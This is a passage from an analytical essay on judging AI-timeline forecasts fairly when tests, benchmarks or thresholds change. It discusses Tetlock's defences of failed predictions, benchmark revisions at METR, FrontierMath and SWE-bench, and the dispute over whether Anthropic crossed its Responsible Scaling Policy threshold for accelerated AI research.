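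The conversion to a date also assumes that later progress will follow the pattern in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI increasingly speeds up its own development during 2027. A pace of 75% up to August 2026 shows that the quieter opening was roughly right, but someone who expects progress to level off in 2027 could also have predicted that. To test the later part, the group would have to choose its measures and weights now and say what pace by the end of 2027 would make it abandon the scenario's prediction of acceleration.

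## Judging signposts without changing the standard

Even when a signpost has a threshold, a date and a source, people can explain away the result once they know it. They often say the test was poor all along, and sometimes they are right, so a forecaster needs a way to tell the discovery of a real flaw in the test from an excuse.

### When it is fair to revise a test

A flaw is a good reason to discount a result if somebody stated it, or could have, before the result came in. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that when METR published its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that results of 16 hours or longer were unstable because only five of its 228 tasks took people that long. A sceptic who discounts a later 70-hour reading on those tasks is therefore applying a known limit, as is someone who forecasts short timelines and ignores a flat stretch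 above 16 hours.

Almost any flaw looks foreseeable in hindsight, so an objection raised after a result should count only if the facts behind it were available beforehand and the person raising it also applies it to results she likes. If an AI passes a test and she then says the test is too easy to game, she should ask whether she would have cited a failure as evidence for a late date.

Breaking this rule biases a forecast by a measurable amount. The forecaster in the previous section started at 50% and planned to move to 67% if OpenAI's agents reached her threshold and to 36% if they missed it. If she would explain away a success and stay at 50%, but accept a miss, her expected forecast after the test is 42.5%. If she would explain away a miss but accept a success, it is 57.5%. Either way, she can expect her forecast to move 7.5 points without good reason.

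Naam objects that METR's chart overstates what agents can do at work. His objection meets the criterion because METR's original paper already listed ways its tasks differ from real jobs. To be consistent, he would have to accept rapid gains in OpenAI's workplace data as evidence for shorter AI timelines.

Chess is a harder case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, he said that chess did not require thought after all. He was right to change his mind, and he did so openly. But chess programs already relied heavily on searching possible moves in 1979, so he could have seen the problem then. Someone who decides that chess, then language, then mathematics did not require general intelligence after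 all should conclude that she is bad at telling which abilities do, and should put less weight on the next ability she thinks AI lacks.

People who expect AGI soon also reinterpret their predictions. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. His prediction hadn't specified whose code he meant, and he chose the narrower meaning after the deadline. Anthropic later put the share of its own code written by AI at over 80% in May 2026, which is too imprecise to confirm even the narrower claim.

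### Tetlock's list of defences

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long study of 284 experts' forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock catalogued the ways experts defend failed predictions. The table paraphrases six of them, with invented examples about AI.

| Defence | From someone who expected AI early | From someone who expected it late | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed no company would pause" | "I meant models without tools" | The forecast stated the condition |
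| An outside shock interfered | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | "Nobody could have expected so much spending" | The shock was large enough to explain the miss |
| I was almost right | "The agents missed by two points" | "They passed by only two points" | She treats narrow wins the same way |
| Right, but early | "It will come a year later" | "Progress will stall, just not yet" | She gave a date at which she would give up |
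| It was the right mistake | "Better to warn people too soon" | "Better to avoid hype" | It defends a warning, not a probability |
| Unlikely things happen | "I gave delay a 20% chance" | "I gave this a 20% chance" | About a fifth of her 20% forecasts come true |

These defences can be sound, but Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed were more inclined to use them than experts whose predictions had succeeded.

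A timeline is a prediction about timing, so AI forecasters who say they were "right, but early" concede more than they would with any other defence, though this one is the most tempting. The AI Futures Project makes a more careful version of this defence in its comparison of events with *AI 2027*, where it describes a missed date as a slower pace of progress.

Tetlock also asked experts to state in advance how much different outcomes would change their minds. Those who turned out to be wrong generally updated less than they had said they would. Writing down the numbers is therefore not enough, and someone also has to compare them with how much the forecaster later updates.

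### When the measure itself changes

A standard can change unintentionally when the organisation that runs a measure revises it. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its AI question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. The new question would include a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot.

Suppose a forecaster had written a signpost earlier that year for 15% of firms to be using AI by the end of 2026. The new question gave 17.3% in its first month, so she could have declared success a year early without any firm changing what it did. She needs to convert her threshold, using a period that both questions cover:

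new threshold = old threshold × (new reading ÷ old reading, for the same period)

If the old question would have given 10% that month, simple multiplication turns her 15% into 26%. That method can push a share above 100%, so multiplying the odds is safer, and it gives 24.9%. The share in early October 2026 was 24.6%, just short of both figures, and the Bureau then reworded the question again. She should treat such a close result as almost no evidence either way.

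When a benchmark's tasks change, one conversion factor may not be enough to make the old and new results comparable. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 lowered its estimates for some models and raised them for others. No single factor could join the two series, so a forecaster can measure growth only within each one.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is easier to repair, because testers can regrade saved answers with a corrected key. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier, down from 50. The correction came out before GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September, so nobody can reasonably call it an excuse for that result. The errors also can't explain most of the rise from about 5% in 2025. Even if the hardest tier had the same error rate and every error had cost the early models a correct answer,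 their true score would have been only about 47%. Anyone who used the 5% score as evidence for a late date should still reconsider how much weight it deserved.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, could not be repaired this way. OpenAI stopped treating it as a useful measure in February 2026 after auditing 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so scores stuck in the low 80s might reflect the limits of the test rather than of AI. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. No one can separate the effects of these two flaws in old scores, so a signpost that depends on this test should be void. Both flaws could have been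 found earlier, since the problems came from public code projects and anyone could have checked the tests.

Metaculus has not changed its "weakly general AI" question, but the criteria have become dated. A single system must pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. It must learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. It must also do well on a language test and on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies now train models on much of the web, which contains far more than ten of these exams.

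An AI could therefore have the abilities the question was meant to capture without meeting its criteria. In July 2026, the forecast date was August 2028, which partly reflected when somebody might choose to build and test a suitable system. Rewriting the criteria would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts. Metaculus could instead open a second question with updated criteria and compare the answers of people who forecast both.

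### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its models, contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic would meet this threshold if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet it if the company observed or expected two years of normal progress in one year, AI plausibly accounted for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seemed likely to bring even greater acceleration.

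The threshold was different in 2025. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, new protections would apply if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Replacing every researcher is much harder, so reports that Anthropic had not reached "the threshold" meant different things in the two years.

The dispute in 2026 was about the pace of progress.

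| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Progress has sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of that report | Best estimate just under 2, but a higher figure is plausible |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | One internal indicator implies 1.97; Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
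| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. This left the company with fewer ways to check its position.

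"Less than a factor of 2" was accurate but misleading. At 1.97 times the old pace, two years of progress would take one year and six days, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic still had grounds for its conclusion, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low.

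A forecaster who set a signpost at 2 should not treat 1.97 as a clear miss. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more, and would move her forecast to 67% after a pass and 36% after a miss, she should now be at about 48%, almost where she started.

The November decision did not change the standard, because the policy already allowed Anthropic to rely on expectations. That rule makes sense. As Zinner explains, by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is over, so a company that waits for the trend will take its precautions late.

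Cotra had argued four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it had depends on the comparison period. The policy uses the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made before AI contributed much, while METR's estimate of 1.9x uses March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. If progress in Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 15% faster, the estimate falls to 1.65x. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had observed a doubling.

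The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the expectation. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models it means, how much faster progress will be or when. Anthropic also had METR remove forecasts for future models from its public assessment. Outsiders could have scored a prediction that Anthropic's best model would gain at least 27 points on the company's own capability index in the next year, about twice the earlier trend.

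According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The decision appeared before that analysis, in a prospectus for investors. It deserves some weight because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but much of the evidence behind it is probably also in METR's report.

### Remedies and their costs

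Publishing predictions and plans with dates makes later changes visible. In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original date, so nobody can confirm the delay. Publishing dates in advance would reveal the company's plans to competitors. A company could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a dated document and release the document later. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The company would also have to disclose how many documents it had fingerprinted, because otherwise it could prepare several contradictory plans and reveal only the one that turned out best.

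Outside judges are less likely to favour the forecaster, but they need access to the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's study of Anthropic also took four researchers 11 weeks. An individual forecaster can more easily ask someone who disagrees with her to judge her signposts.

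Running an old test alongside its replacement lets testers convert scores from one to the other. This takes money and staff time, and an old test that every new model passes adds no information. Testers can limit this by running both tests on a handful of models, including some weak ones, and then stopping the old series on an announced date.

Recording the reason for each revision is the easiest remedy, though it gives readers more to read. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original.

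Anthropic handled an earlier change less openly. In 2023, it promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this promise. A linked document comparing versions of the policy described the change, but the main version history didn't mention it. Anthropic replied that its policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds, though the policy no longer included the detailed warning-sign tests the company had promised.

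Too much suspicion of revisions would also do harm. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early safety commitments will be vague and poorly justified, and that companies should improve them as they learn. He suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Frequent revision is a good sign only if outsiders can see which results a company knew when it made each change. A useful record of a revision would give the date, both wordings, the reason, the results known at the time and the verdict under the old wording. A reader who rejects the revision could then score the prediction by its original standard.
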